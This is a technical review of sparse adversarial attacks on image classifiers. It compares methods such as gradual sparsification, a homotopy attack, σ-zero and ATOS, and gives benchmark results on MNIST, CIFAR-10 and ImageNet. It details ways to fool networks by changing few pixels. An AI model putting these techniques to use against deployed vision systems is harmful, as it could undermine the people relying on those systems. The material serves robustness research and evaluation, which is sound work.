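Kanzow and Weiß attacked a small MNIST network on 100 images with three solvers, using the same F and the same count for each. Their two exact-penalty solvers changed about 11 and 29 pixels on average, and a solver based on hard thresholding changed about 17. The choice of solver alone therefore changed the result by a factor of more than 2.5. They did not test an L1 attack, but this spread suggests that when L1 and L0 attacks also use different solvers, the difference in their results may not be due to the norm.

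### Causing the error, then removing changes

Another kind of search finds any perturbation that fools the network, then alternates between removing some of the changes and restoring the error if it has disappeared. GreedyFool's removal stage does a version of this. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) starts from dense perturbations and trims them point by point, which also lets it choose the positions of several patches at once.

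This loop resembles ISP, but the link seems to be only structural. Heshmati and colleagues' survey of earlier sparse attacks includes none built on ISP.

Attacks with a loss term are closer to iterative hard thresholding, which never has to project onto the admissible set. This suits a network because thresholding and clipping are still easy there.

### Why the recovery guarantees do not carry over

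A flat decision boundary is a single equation (m = 1), so neither SL0's guarantees nor those for the L1 norm apply. SL0's main theorem requires k to be at most m/2, which is ½ here and excludes even a perturbation of one element. The later guarantee for SL0's whole search doesn't apply either, because its limit on k is also at most ½. The projection method of Cleju and Ciocoiu would need more than three equations for every four unknowns, but an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has only one equation for 3,072 unknowns.

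A ten-class network has nine wrong classes, each with its own boundary, but an adversarial perturbation only has to cross one of them. The guarantees require equations that all hold at once, so counting all nine boundaries doesn't help.

As with L1 minimisation, an attack can succeed without a guarantee, because any perturbation with few changes is enough. For example, SL0 works on the single equation s₁ + 2s₂ = 2, which its theorem doesn't cover. Starting from the least-squares solution (0.4, 0.8), it comes within 0.001 of (0, 1) with σ at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, μ = 1 and three steps at each σ.

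Having many good solutions can also cause problems, though. For s₁ + s₂ = 1, SL0 starts at (0.5, 0.5) and always treats both elements alike, so it stays there. Minimising the L1 norm doesn't favour a sparse solution either, because the norm is 1 everywhere between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Random noise breaks an exact tie, but an image has many neighbouring pixels with similar weights, and these near-ties may still slow the search or leave more changes than necessary.

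So an attack doesn't need a unique answer, but it does need some assurance that the search will end at a sparse perturbation, and little such assurance exists. *Non-Lipschitz Attack* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which penalises the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ instead of the number of nonzero entries, notes that work on sparse attacks contains few theoretical results. The case for these methods therefore has to rest mostly on experiments.

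### Gradual sparsification and the SCAD penalty

*Fast adversarial attacks to deep neural networks through gradual sparsification* (Amini, Heshmati and Ghaemmaghami, 2024) introduced the gradual sparsification attack (GSA), which starts with a dense perturbation and makes it sparser step by step using proximal mappings. The sparsity penalty can be the L1 norm, the L0 norm or SCAD, the penalty that gave the best results for iterative proximal projection on linear systems.

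SCAD penalises small changes as the L1 norm does and changes larger than aλ as the count does, where λ is the threshold. The next table applies the three thresholding rules to a four-element perturbation, with λ = 0.1 and a = 4.

| Change before | L1 (soft) | SCAD | L0 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
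| Total | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

If every element has a weight of 2, the perturbation raises the score by 2 before thresholding. After thresholding, the increase is 1.3 with the L1 rule, 1.6 with SCAD and 1.9 with the L0 rule, and gradient steps on the loss have to make up the difference. The L1 rule repeatedly shrinks the large changes that a sparse attack most needs. The L0 rule doesn't shrink them, but it either keeps an element unchanged or sets it to zero, which is risky early on, when the elements of a dense perturbation are similar in size. SCAD is a compromise between the two.

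The most direct way to test the L1 norm against non-convex alternatives would be to run GSA with each penalty and keep everything else fixed. The comparison by Heshmati and colleagues uses only the SCAD version, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the gradual schedule. It does show how GSA compares with PGD₀, which keeps a fixed number of pixels. Each table cell gives changed elements, then changed pixels. The hardest target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

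| Network and goal | GSA with SCAD | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, any wrong class | 21, 15 | 21, 7 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, hardest target | 51, 38 | 65, 22 |
| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, any wrong class | 548, 503 | 1,179, 393 |
| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, hardest target | 1,532, 1,338 | 7,478, 2,496 |
| ViT-S/16 on ImageNet, any wrong class | 165, 142 | 509, 170 |
| ViT-S/16 on ImageNet, hardest target | 631, 520 | 8,883, 2,966 |

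Both attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. GSA minimises the number of elements changed and PGD₀ the number of pixels, so each has an advantage on its own measure. PGD₀ changed fewer pixels on the small network, and on ResNet-152 when any wrong class counted as a success. With the hardest targets on ImageNet, GSA changed far fewer elements and pixels, though it took about 1.3 to 3.2 times as long. Amini, Heshmati and Ghaemmaghami also worked on the later paper, so GSA is unlikely to have been poorly tuned.

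GSA changes many more pixels when each change must be faint. On the small CIFAR-10 network, limiting each change to about 0.03 raised the number of changed pixels from 15 to 76.

### The homotopy attack

GSA begins with many changes and removes them. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, go the other way. "Homotopy" here means solving a series of penalised problems with a falling λ, each starting from the previous answer:

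1. Raise λ until a single step leaves the perturbation at zero, then lower it until the perturbation just begins to move. Multiply this value by a constant to get the starting λ.
2. Run accelerated proximal steps at this λ, but let the number of changed elements grow by no more than a set amount.
3. Lower λ and continue from the current perturbation.

The cap in step 2 is necessary because, without it, a slightly lower λ can add many elements at once. When the average change is small compared with the permitted maximum, the attack temporarily tightens the cap, which favours enlarging existing changes over adding new ones. The falling λ acts like ISP's falling threshold.

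The proximal step takes the box into account exactly. Let v be an element's change after a gradient step and c the value after clipping to the permitted range. The step keeps c if

v² − (v − c)² > 2λ/L

and otherwise sets the element to zero, where 1/L is the length of the gradient step. The left-hand side measures how much closer c is to v than zero is.

In the three-element example with L = 1, the gradient step from zero gives (3, 2, 2), and clipping gives (0.1, 1, 1). The left-hand side is 0.59 for the first element and 3 for each of the others. Ordinary hard thresholding would rank the first element highest, because it has the largest v, but here it ranks last. More generally, when the gradient step from zero overshoots the room, the rule keeps an element if

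|wᵢ| × roomᵢ − (L/2) × roomᵢ² > λ

When steps are long (small L), this is close to ranking elements by weight times room, which gives the fewest changes for a linear score. In this case, an attack that penalises the number of changed elements corrects the flaw in L1 minimisation without extra computation.

The correction matters less in the setting Zhu and colleagues care about most, where they also limit every change to a small ε, such as 0.05, to make the perturbation hard to see. Most elements then have exactly ε of room, so ranking them by weight times room is almost the same as ranking them by weight, as L1 minimisation does. Any large gain over L1 methods under such a limit probably comes more from the search than from the norm.

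For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues report a 100% success rate with an average of 43% fewer changes than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet, and similar maximum changes. The group-wise version did much worse when Heshmati and colleagues tested it under a limit on how visible the changes could be. In the untargeted setting, it succeeded on only 63% of CIFAR-10 images and took about 1,200 times as long as StrAttack, an older group-wise attack that succeeded on all of them.

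### One sparse perturbation for a whole dataset

*Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues, 2024) applies thresholding to a universal attack, which looks for a single perturbation that causes errors on many images. The attack fixes a budget of K pixels and minimises the perturbation's L2 norm plus a weighted loss over MNIST's 60,000 training images. Computing the gradient over all of these images at every step would be slow, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample.

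Each iteration takes a gradient step of limited length and keeps the K largest elements. If the estimated objective has fallen enough, the algorithm accepts the result and raises the length limit. Otherwise it discards the result and lowers the limit.

Accuracy fell steadily as K grew, and the examples include other digits that the network classified as a 5 after 25 of their 784 pixels had changed. Targeted perturbations lowered accuracy more than untargeted ones, even though sending an image to a chosen wrong class is also an untargeted success. This is probably because the untargeted version picks the easiest wrong class for each image separately, so a single shared perturbation has to move images towards different classes.

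Bergamaschi and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, with probability 1, to an L-stationary point, meaning one that a gradient step of length 1/L followed by thresholding would leave unchanged. In their example, K = 1, the point is (0, 1) and the gradient is (−4, 0). No small change to the second element helps, but increasing the first would lower the objective quickly. A gradient step gives (4/L, 1), so thresholding keeps the first element if L is below 4 and the second if L is above 4.

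The theorem guarantees stationarity only for some L, which may be very large. Any point with K non-zero elements meets that condition if the derivatives for those elements are zero. The result therefore shows that the attack has chosen good values for the pixels it changes, but other pixels might have been better. The theorem also assumes a smooth objective and no box constraint, whereas the attack has a non-smooth objective and a box constraint.

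### Abrupt changes in the best set of pixels

Choosing which pixels to change is the hard part, and there is some evidence that this choice can be unstable. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied how a network's loss under attack varies with its weights during adversarial training. The loss surface was more "craggy" under an L0 limit than under L1, L2 or L-infinity limits, and its largest curvatures were higher even when the L0 attack could change only one pixel.

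Their explanation is that a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, which makes the gradient of the loss jump. The jump can be larger when the old and new perturbations are farther apart. With the budgets they list for CIFAR-10, two perturbations within the L0 limit of 360 elements can be 26.8 apart in the L2 norm, because they may change entirely different elements. The corresponding distances are about 6.9 for an L1 limit of 24, 3.5 for an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 1 for an L2 limit of 0.5.

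This can't be the whole explanation. With a budget of one pixel, the L0 limit allows a distance of at most about 2.4, which is less than the L1 and L-infinity limits allow, yet the measured surface was still rougher. The compared networks were also trained with different methods, which may account for part of the difference.

The finding applies only indirectly to attacks such as GSA, because an attack keeps the weights fixed and searches over inputs, and the loss at a given input is the same whichever norm the tester uses. But the same mechanism may well affect attacks. Gradual methods rely on the best answer changing only slightly when the threshold is lowered a little or the penalty is made a little sharper. If the best set of pixels can change abruptly, a search that follows the old set will miss the new one, as SL0 does on the linear system where its minimum jumps.

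Zhong and colleagues also trained a network against a one-step attack with a budget of 20 pixels. The network classified 77.5% of clean test images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by that attack, so the attack raised accuracy. Scaling down the attack's changes made it slightly more effective, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. A combination of stronger sparse attacks with the same budget reduced accuracy to zero. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, and adjusting their values could not make up for that. An attack therefore needs to be able to replace pixels as it runs, which is difficult if it only adds or only removes changes.

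## Sigma-zero: a smoothed count with a threshold that adapts

The σ-zero attack can add and remove changes throughout a run, so it can replace elements it chose badly. It combines a smoothed count with hard thresholding, and its threshold goes up or down depending on whether the network currently makes an error.

### The objective

Cinà and colleagues replace the original problem with

minimise L(δ) + (1/n) Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

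The loss L equals the margin plus 1 while the network still predicts the correct class, and 0 once it misclassifies the input. The second term is the smoothed count divided by the number of input elements, so it is always below 1. Any perturbation that causes an error therefore has a lower objective than any perturbation that does not. This means the two terms don't need a weight between them, whereas other attacks have to search for a weight on each image.

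The added 1 matters only for this argument, since σ-zero ignores the jump when it computes gradients. In practice, the margin guides the search until the network misclassifies the input. The margin's gradient then becomes zero, so the attack follows only the gradient of the smoothed count and starts removing changes. If it removes too much, the prediction becomes correct again and the margin guides the search once more.

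### SL0's curve with a squared width

In SL0's notation, this smoothed count is s²/(s² + σ²). It is SL0's alternative curve, which Mohimani and colleagues listed as σ²/(s² + σ²), changed to count nonzeros instead of zeros. The σ in the σ-zero formula is the square of SL0's width, so the default of 0.001 corresponds to a width of about 0.032.

| Size of change | 0.004 (one colour step) | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
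|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount counted | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Cinà and colleagues' σ-zero paper does not credit SL0 for this formula. An earlier version attributes it to a 2000 paper by Osborne, Presnell and Turlach on the lasso, a regression method based on the L1 norm. The published version names no source and derives the formula by writing the L0 norm as the sum of squared signs and replacing each sign with the smooth function δᵢ/√(δᵢ² + σ), whose square is the formula above.

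*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, used a smoothed count for the opposite purpose, to increase the number of active neurons so that a network wastes energy. The attack needed a count because maximising the L2 norm made the active neurons' outputs larger without activating more of them. A large σ approximated the count poorly, and a very small one had the same difficulties as the exact L0 norm.

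### One iteration

σ-zero starts with no changes, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3. It then repeats these steps, usually 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute value, so that its largest component is 1 or −1.
3. Move δ against this gradient by η times its value, and clip the result so that x + δ stays in the box.
4. Set every element of δ smaller than τ in magnitude to zero.
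5. Reduce η along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.
6. If the network now errs, raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.
7. If the network errs and δ has fewer non-zero elements than the best perturbation so far, save it.

At the end, σ-zero returns the best perturbation it saved, so it does no harm if a later step loses the error.

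Thresholding after clipping helps in the earlier three-element example, where L1 minimisation failed. The weights were 3, 2 and 2, the room was 0.1, 1 and 1, and the score had to rise by 2. The first normalised step is (1, 0.67, 0.67), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0.67, 0.67). The threshold then removes the first element, despite its large weight, because it has too little room. The remaining changes raise the score by 2.67, more than the required 2.

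σ-zero still misses the best answer here, which is to change only one of the last two elements. The two have the same weight and the same room, so every step treats them alike, and it can only keep both or drop both. SL0 failed on s₁ + s₂ = 1 for the same reason. If the weights differ, the smoothed count helps to separate the elements, because its slope is steeper for smaller changes. With changes of 0.67 and 0.6, it pushes the smaller one towards zero about 37% harder.

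Early steps are too long for σ-zero to use this small difference. Normalisation gives the element with the steepest slope a full step of η, which is close to 1 at the start. In the three-element example, the second iteration moves both changes back to zero, and the search starts over. As η falls, σ-zero can shrink one element without setting the others to zero.

### Why smoothing alone leaves tiny changes

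Very small changes add almost nothing to the smoothed count, so minimising it can favour a perturbation that changes every element slightly. Suppose that all 3,072 elements of a CIFAR-10 image have the same weight, and that the changes must sum to 1 to cause an error. Changing one element by 1 gives a smoothed count of 0.999, while changing every element by 0.0003 gives only 0.33, so minimising the count would select the dense perturbation.

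The earlier version of Cinà and colleagues' paper argues that only minimum-norm adversarial examples solve the new problem. This would be true with the exact count, but it can be false with the smoothed one. In the example, the sparse perturbation has the lower smoothed count only if the width is below about 0.018. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 elements, the width would have to be below about 0.0026.

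SL0 deals with small values by reducing its width during the search, while σ-zero keeps its width fixed and uses the threshold to remove changes of 0.0003 immediately.

### How the attack differs from SL0 and ISP

| | SL0 | ISP | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Least-squares solution | Usually the least-squares solution | No changes |
| Smoothing width | Falls in stages | Falls in stages, or no smoothing | Fixed at 0.032 |
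| Threshold | Implied by the width, only falls | Only falls | Rises after an error, falls otherwise |
| How it meets the constraint | Projection after every step | Projection after every step | Margin loss while the prediction is correct |
| Result | Often small values in place of zeros | Often small values in place of zeros | Exact zeros |

Cinà and colleagues call the thresholding step an adaptive projection, but in ISP's terms it is sparsification, because it sets small elements to zero. Projection in ISP means moving the perturbation to the nearest one that causes an error, and σ-zero has no step that does this.

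The two kinds of threshold also have different purposes. ISP starts with a high threshold to make the early problem easier, then lowers it gradually, which is a form of graduated non-convexity. σ-zero adjusts its threshold according to the network's predictions. A run of errors suggests that some changes are unnecessary, so the attack raises the threshold, and it lowers the threshold after a run of correct predictions. With the initial settings, about 30 correct predictions in a row lower the threshold from 0.3 to almost zero. The width never changes, so σ-zero does not use graduated non-convexity in SL0's sense, and SL0's convergence results do not apply to it.

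### Results against other minimum-norm attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on all 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every attack counted changes element-wise and ran for up to 1,000 iterations with its default settings. σ-zero used the same settings on every network in the table below. They compared it with four other attacks designed for, or adapted to, the L0 norm:

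- The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) starts from a misclassified point and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image. One version starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class.
- The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) takes cheap gradient steps and was designed for several norms.
- The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) adds random noise to selected elements.
- Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) minimises relaxations of the L0 norm.

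The table gives the median number of changed elements. The last column gives the share of images on which σ-zero succeeded with at most 24 changes. BB here is the version that starts from another image.

| Network | σ-zero | BB | FMN | VFGA | PDPGD | σ-zero within 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 16 | 19 | 29 | 27 | 38 | 83.8% |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 9 | 89 | 24 | 57 | 42 | 98.0% |
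| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 27 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 11 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 63 | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 15 | 17 | 33 | 34 | 55 | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 training (Croce and Hein) | 32 | 34 | 52 | 51 | 75 | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 training (Jiang and colleagues) | 20 | 22 | 34 | 28 | 66 | 55.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | – | 82.6% |
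| ImageNet, L-infinity training (Engstrom and colleagues) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | – | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 23 | 31 | 58 | 66 | – | 50.7% |

σ-zero had the lowest median in every row, and with no limit on the number of changes it succeeded on every image. The ordinary version of BB did better than the one in the table on MNIST, with a median of 18 on both networks. On three of the four defended CIFAR-10 networks in the table, though, it found no perturbation at all for most images.

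The success rates include images that the network misclassified before any attack, for which the smallest perturbation is zero. The L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 89.7% of clean images correctly, so an attack that did nothing would score 10.3%. The effect is larger on ImageNet, where the Engstrom network misclassifies about 37% of clean images. This accounts for much of the 76.9% success rate and helps explain the median of 3. On two other ImageNet networks, every attack had a median of 0. These errors do not affect the ranking, because every attack gets the same credit for them, but they make the networks look easier to fool than they are.

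BB came closest to σ-zero in sparsity but took much longer. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, it was about 3 to 12 times slower. On the undefended ImageNet network, it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. Both made about 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes, so the extra time went on BB's own calculations. FMN took about as long as σ-zero or somewhat less. VFGA was often faster than σ-zero and needed fewer queries, but it used more memory. It used 11.7 GB on the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.5 GB for σ-zero, and ran out of memory on ImageNet with 40 GB available.

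### Shorter runs and fixed budgets

σ-zero loses its lead in short runs. With 100 iterations, BB needed a median of 37 changes on the first L1-trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 43 for σ-zero. It was also slightly ahead on the second L1-trained network and on the L2-trained one. But BB's 100 iterations took 0.40 seconds on the first network, and σ-zero can run 1,000 iterations there in 0.43 seconds and reach a median of 32. BB is therefore the better choice when queries are scarce, and σ-zero when time is.

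Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks: PGD₀, the random search Sparse-RS, and two versions of Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients to choose elements and their values. On ImageNet, with a budget of 100 elements, σ-zero's success rate on the four main networks was about 4 to 13 percentage points higher than the best result from Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD.

The results on CIFAR-10 were closer. On the second L1-trained network, one version of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 84.6% of images within 50 changes, compared with 82.7% for σ-zero. On the L-infinity-trained network, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 77.1% to 72.5% within 24 changes. When both attacks ran five times as long with the same limit, Sparse-RS led by 82.9% to 80.9%, although σ-zero stayed ahead within 50 changes. Random search makes slower progress because it ignores gradients, but that seems to matter less when the attack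 runs longer.

### Results against L1 attacks

The same experiments include the L1-based attacks SparseFool and EAD. The table gives the median number of changed elements. The percentages are SparseFool's success rates with no limit on changes; the other two attacks succeeded on every image.

| Network | SparseFool | EAD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 469 (97.0%) | 49 | 16 |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 463 (91.7%) | 48 | 9 |
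| CIFAR-10, undefended | 3,072 (56.6%) | 126 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 3,072 (56.4%) | 90 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 3,070 (98.7%) | 360 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 training (Croce and Hein) | 3,072 (58.3%) | 800 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 training (Jiang and colleagues) | 69 (91.1%) | 768 | 20 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | – | 460 | 5 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | – | 572 | 23 |

The SparseFool results here probably don't reflect how well the method works. In Modas and colleagues' tests on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the median perturbation changed at most 13 pixels, or 39 elements, and the attack almost never failed. Here, the median perturbation on an undefended network changes every element in the image, and the attack failed on over 40% of images. The networks differ, but the implementation or its settings are a more likely cause of the gap than the L1 norm.

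EAD's results are more credible. Its median of 126 on the undefended network is consistent with the rough lower bound of 100 that its published norms imply. EAD also made about 5,700 queries per image on the L-infinity-trained network, compared with σ-zero's 2,000, so σ-zero's advantage does not come from a longer search. In the example images, EAD scattered many faint changes across the picture, as expected from an attack that limits their total size.

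σ-zero changed between about 3 and 90 times fewer elements than EAD in these rows. This is strong evidence that σ-zero is the better attack for the L0 norm, but not that the smoothed count is the reason. σ-zero also normalises its gradients and removes small changes with a threshold that starts at 0.3. A direct test would keep both of those features and replace the smoothed count with an L1 penalty, and the paper does not include one.

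### Which parts make the perturbation sparse

Cinà and colleagues removed some of the attack's parts in turn. The table gives the median number of changed elements on two CIFAR-10 networks. The paper labels these networks inconsistently, but the full attack's results match those for the two L1-trained networks.

| Version of σ-zero | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
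| Threshold fixed at its initial value | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalisation | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |
| No threshold, no normalisation | 3,004 | 3,064 |

Without a threshold, σ-zero changes almost every element, as the calculation with equal weights suggested. Having a threshold matters far more than letting it adapt. With normalised gradients, the adaptive threshold made almost no difference to the median and raised the success rate within 50 changes by only 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points. Without normalisation, it reduced the median from 505 to 65 on the first network. Adaptation therefore seems mainly to protect against steps of the wrong size.

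Every version in the table includes the smoothed count, so this test cannot show how much the count contributes. It may contribute little, because it has nearly the same effect as the threshold. Once the model misclassifies the input, the count pushes the smallest remaining changes hardest toward zero, and a rising threshold also removes those changes first.

A separate test varied σ from 0.1 to 0.0000001 and the initial threshold from 0 to 0.5. The median stayed between 12 and 14 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and between 5 and 7 on the undefended ImageNet network. The effect is surprisingly small, since σ is supposed to control how well the formula approximates the L0 norm.

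The normalisation step explains most of the method's insensitivity to σ. For a change δᵢ much larger than the width, the slope of the smoothed count is about 2σ/δᵢ³. Once the network misclassifies the input, the gradient comes entirely from the smoothed count, and dividing by the largest component cancels the factor 2σ. The remaining direction depends only on 1/δᵢ³, so changing σ has almost no effect on the step as long as the width stays well below the changes that remain after thresholding.

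### Networks trained against sparse attacks

The default settings fail on the networks where a sparse attack is most needed. Cinà and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to resist L0 attacks. The table gives the median number of changes and the success rate within 50 changes.

| Attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, default settings | 144, 15.9% | 187, 21.3% |
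| BB, starting from another image | 183, 18.6% | 290, 19.8% |
| FMN | 32, 74.8% | 26, 78.2% |
| σ-zero with σ = 1 and τ starting at 0.1 | 27, 85.1% | 22, 90.1% |

A tester who relied on the defaults would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both networks. Running FMN, which is less effective than σ-zero on the other networks, would have revealed the mistake. This also weakens the paper's claim that σ-zero needs no careful tuning.

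The settings that work here barely approximate a count. With σ = 1, the width is 1, so even the largest possible change counts as only half an element. The penalty's slope also varies little for changes between 0.3 and 1, from 0.50 to 0.65, whereas with the default σ the slope at 0.3 is about 36 times the slope at 1. On these networks, then, σ-zero did best with a penalty that acts much like the L1 norm on large changes, combined with a threshold. The two settings changed together, though, so the improvement may come partly from the lower initial threshold.

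### An independent test with pixels

σ-zero has performed well in benchmarks by teams that include some of its own authors. Cinà and colleagues report that it came close to the combined result of all the attacks in one of these, AttackBench, which compared more than 100 gradient-based attacks.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a competing attack called GRS, reports less favourable results for σ-zero. Its evaluation used the official σ-zero code with default settings and 10,000 iterations, and measured how many images the network still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The budgets were in pixels, not elements. The strongest established test was sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD and counts a success if any of them succeeds.

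| Network and budget | σ-zero | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended, 5 pixels | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, nine defended networks, 20 pixels | 18.8–37.1% | 4.7–13.7% | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against sparse attacks, 20 pixels | 78.4%, 85.8% | 35.2%, 61.3% | 34.8%, 58.0% |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 8.1% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
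| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 pixels | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Counting changes by pixel puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because its objective does not encourage the changed colour values to be in the same pixels. If it changes one colour value in each of 21 pixels, it exceeds a budget of 20 pixels with only 21 changes.

Three ImageNet networks appear in both papers, so the results can be roughly compared. In the original test, with a budget of 50 elements, σ-zero left 34.9% of images correctly classified on XCiT-S12, 8.6% on the Wong network and 7.2% on a ResNet-18 by Salman and colleagues. In the other paper, with 50 pixels and ten times as many iterations, the figures were 37.2%, 6.9% and 5.5%. The test images differed, but the results are close enough to support the original measurements. They also suggest that σ-zero gained little from being able to change all three colour values in each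 pixel.

The poor results on CIFAR-10 therefore show that σ-zero's output can greatly overstate robustness when the budget is in pixels, but not that σ-zero is weak at its own task of changing few elements. The results on the two networks trained against sparse attacks are poor partly because *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used the default settings, which had already failed on such networks in the original tests. It also found that gradients on these networks tended to rank pixels in the wrong order, which would hurt any attack that follows them closely. The success of σ-zero with σ = 1 suggests that these gradients still contain useful information, but nobody has yet reported how that version performs with a pixel budget.

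## ATOS: smoothed L0 for elements, pixels and groups of pixels

Heshmati and colleagues introduced ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity) in 2025. Unlike σ-zero, it can count whole pixels or blocks of neighbouring pixels as well as single elements. It also stays closer to SL0 than σ-zero does, keeping both the Gaussian curve and the falling width.

### The objective

ATOS tries to solve

minimise λ · CE(x + δ) + λₛ · (smoothed count of δ) + λ∞ · (largest change in δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

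CE is the cross-entropy towards a wrong class, i.e. the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to that class. In an untargeted attack, ATOS reselects the most probable wrong class at every iteration.

σ-zero's loss switches off as soon as the network errs, but cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. ATOS's loss therefore keeps pushing the wrong class's probability from, say, 60% towards 100%, which may take more changes than the error itself needs.

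The last term is optional and keeps the changes faint. ATOS uses a smooth approximation to its gradient, which gives element k the following share of the push towards zero:

exp(p|δₖ|) / Σ exp(p|δᵢ|)

The experiments use p = 10,000. At this value, the term acts on the largest changes and has almost no effect on an element even one colour step smaller.

### One exponential per group

SL0 adds 1 − exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²) for each element. For a group of elements, ATOS puts the sum of their squares into a single exponential:

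1 − exp(−(sum of δᵢ² over the group) / 2σ²)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this is 1 minus the product of the factors exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²). A factor is 1 for an unchanged element and close to 0 for a change several times larger than σ, and one factor close to 0 makes the whole product close to 0. A group with one large change therefore adds almost 1 to the total, and changing the rest of the group adds very little. As σ tends to 0, the total tends to the number of groups that contain any change. Heshmati and colleagues trace the version with separate groups to a 2010 paper by Hamidi Ghalehjegh, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, and add the version with overlapping groups.

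The gradient shows how this concentrates changes. For element j, it is δⱼ/σ² times the group's exponential. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and a pixel's red value has changed by 0.1. If green and blue have not changed, the exponential is 0.61. If green has changed by 0.3, the exponential is 0.0067, so the gradient for red is 90 times smaller. Once one colour in a pixel has changed a lot, changing the others adds little to the smoothed L0.

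ATOS forms blocks by sliding a square window across the image and treating each position as a group. A 6 × 6 colour image has 108 elements, 36 pixels and 25 positions for a 2 × 2 window that moves one pixel at a time. The table compares three perturbations of such an image, none of which touches its edge.

| Perturbation | Elements | Pixels | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour in each of four scattered pixels | 4 | 4 | 16 |
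| All colours in each of three scattered pixels | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| All colours in one 2 × 2 block | 12 | 4 | 9 |

If all three cause an error, the first is best element-wise, the second pixel-wise and the third group-wise.

The overlap matters because the position of a useful block isn't known in advance. If the windows tiled the image without overlapping, a 2 × 2 block that matched a tile would count as one group, but the same block moved one pixel down and one across would count as four, as many as four scattered pixels. Overlapping windows give a block the same count wherever it lies, except near the edges. A corner pixel belongs to only one window and an interior pixel to four, so changes near the edges count for less unless the windows extend past them.

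### From a wide curve to single colour steps

ATOS runs as follows:

1. Start with no changes and a large σ.
2. Take 200 gradient steps on the objective, with the smoothed count multiplied by σ², and clip to the box after each step.
3. Reduce σ, usually by half, and continue from the current perturbation.
4. After the last stage, round the image to whole colour values.
5. If the network does not predict the wrong class, raise λ by a factor of 1.5 or 2 and start again from zero.

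ATOS chooses the first σ so that each group's term starts out convex, which holds while the L2 norm of the group's changes is at most σ. A single element can change by at most 1, so σ starts at 1 in the element-wise attack. The changes to a pixel's three colour values can have a norm of up to √3, so σ starts at 1.73 in the pixel-wise attack. SL0 would start with a larger σ, but a smaller one speeds up the search.

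For overlapping groups of v elements, Heshmati and colleagues prove that σ ≥ √(2v − 1) is enough when each element can change by up to 1. This bound is stricter than necessary because a sum of convex functions is convex, so σ ≥ √v is enough with or without overlap. For a 4 × 4 colour window, which has 48 elements, √v is about 6.9. In practice, they recommend starting with a smaller σ, about 4.8 for this window, again for speed.

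This convexity is of limited help because it applies only to the smoothed count, which is minimised by a zero perturbation. The cross-entropy of a neural network is generally not convex in the input, so the full objective can have several local minima even at the largest σ.

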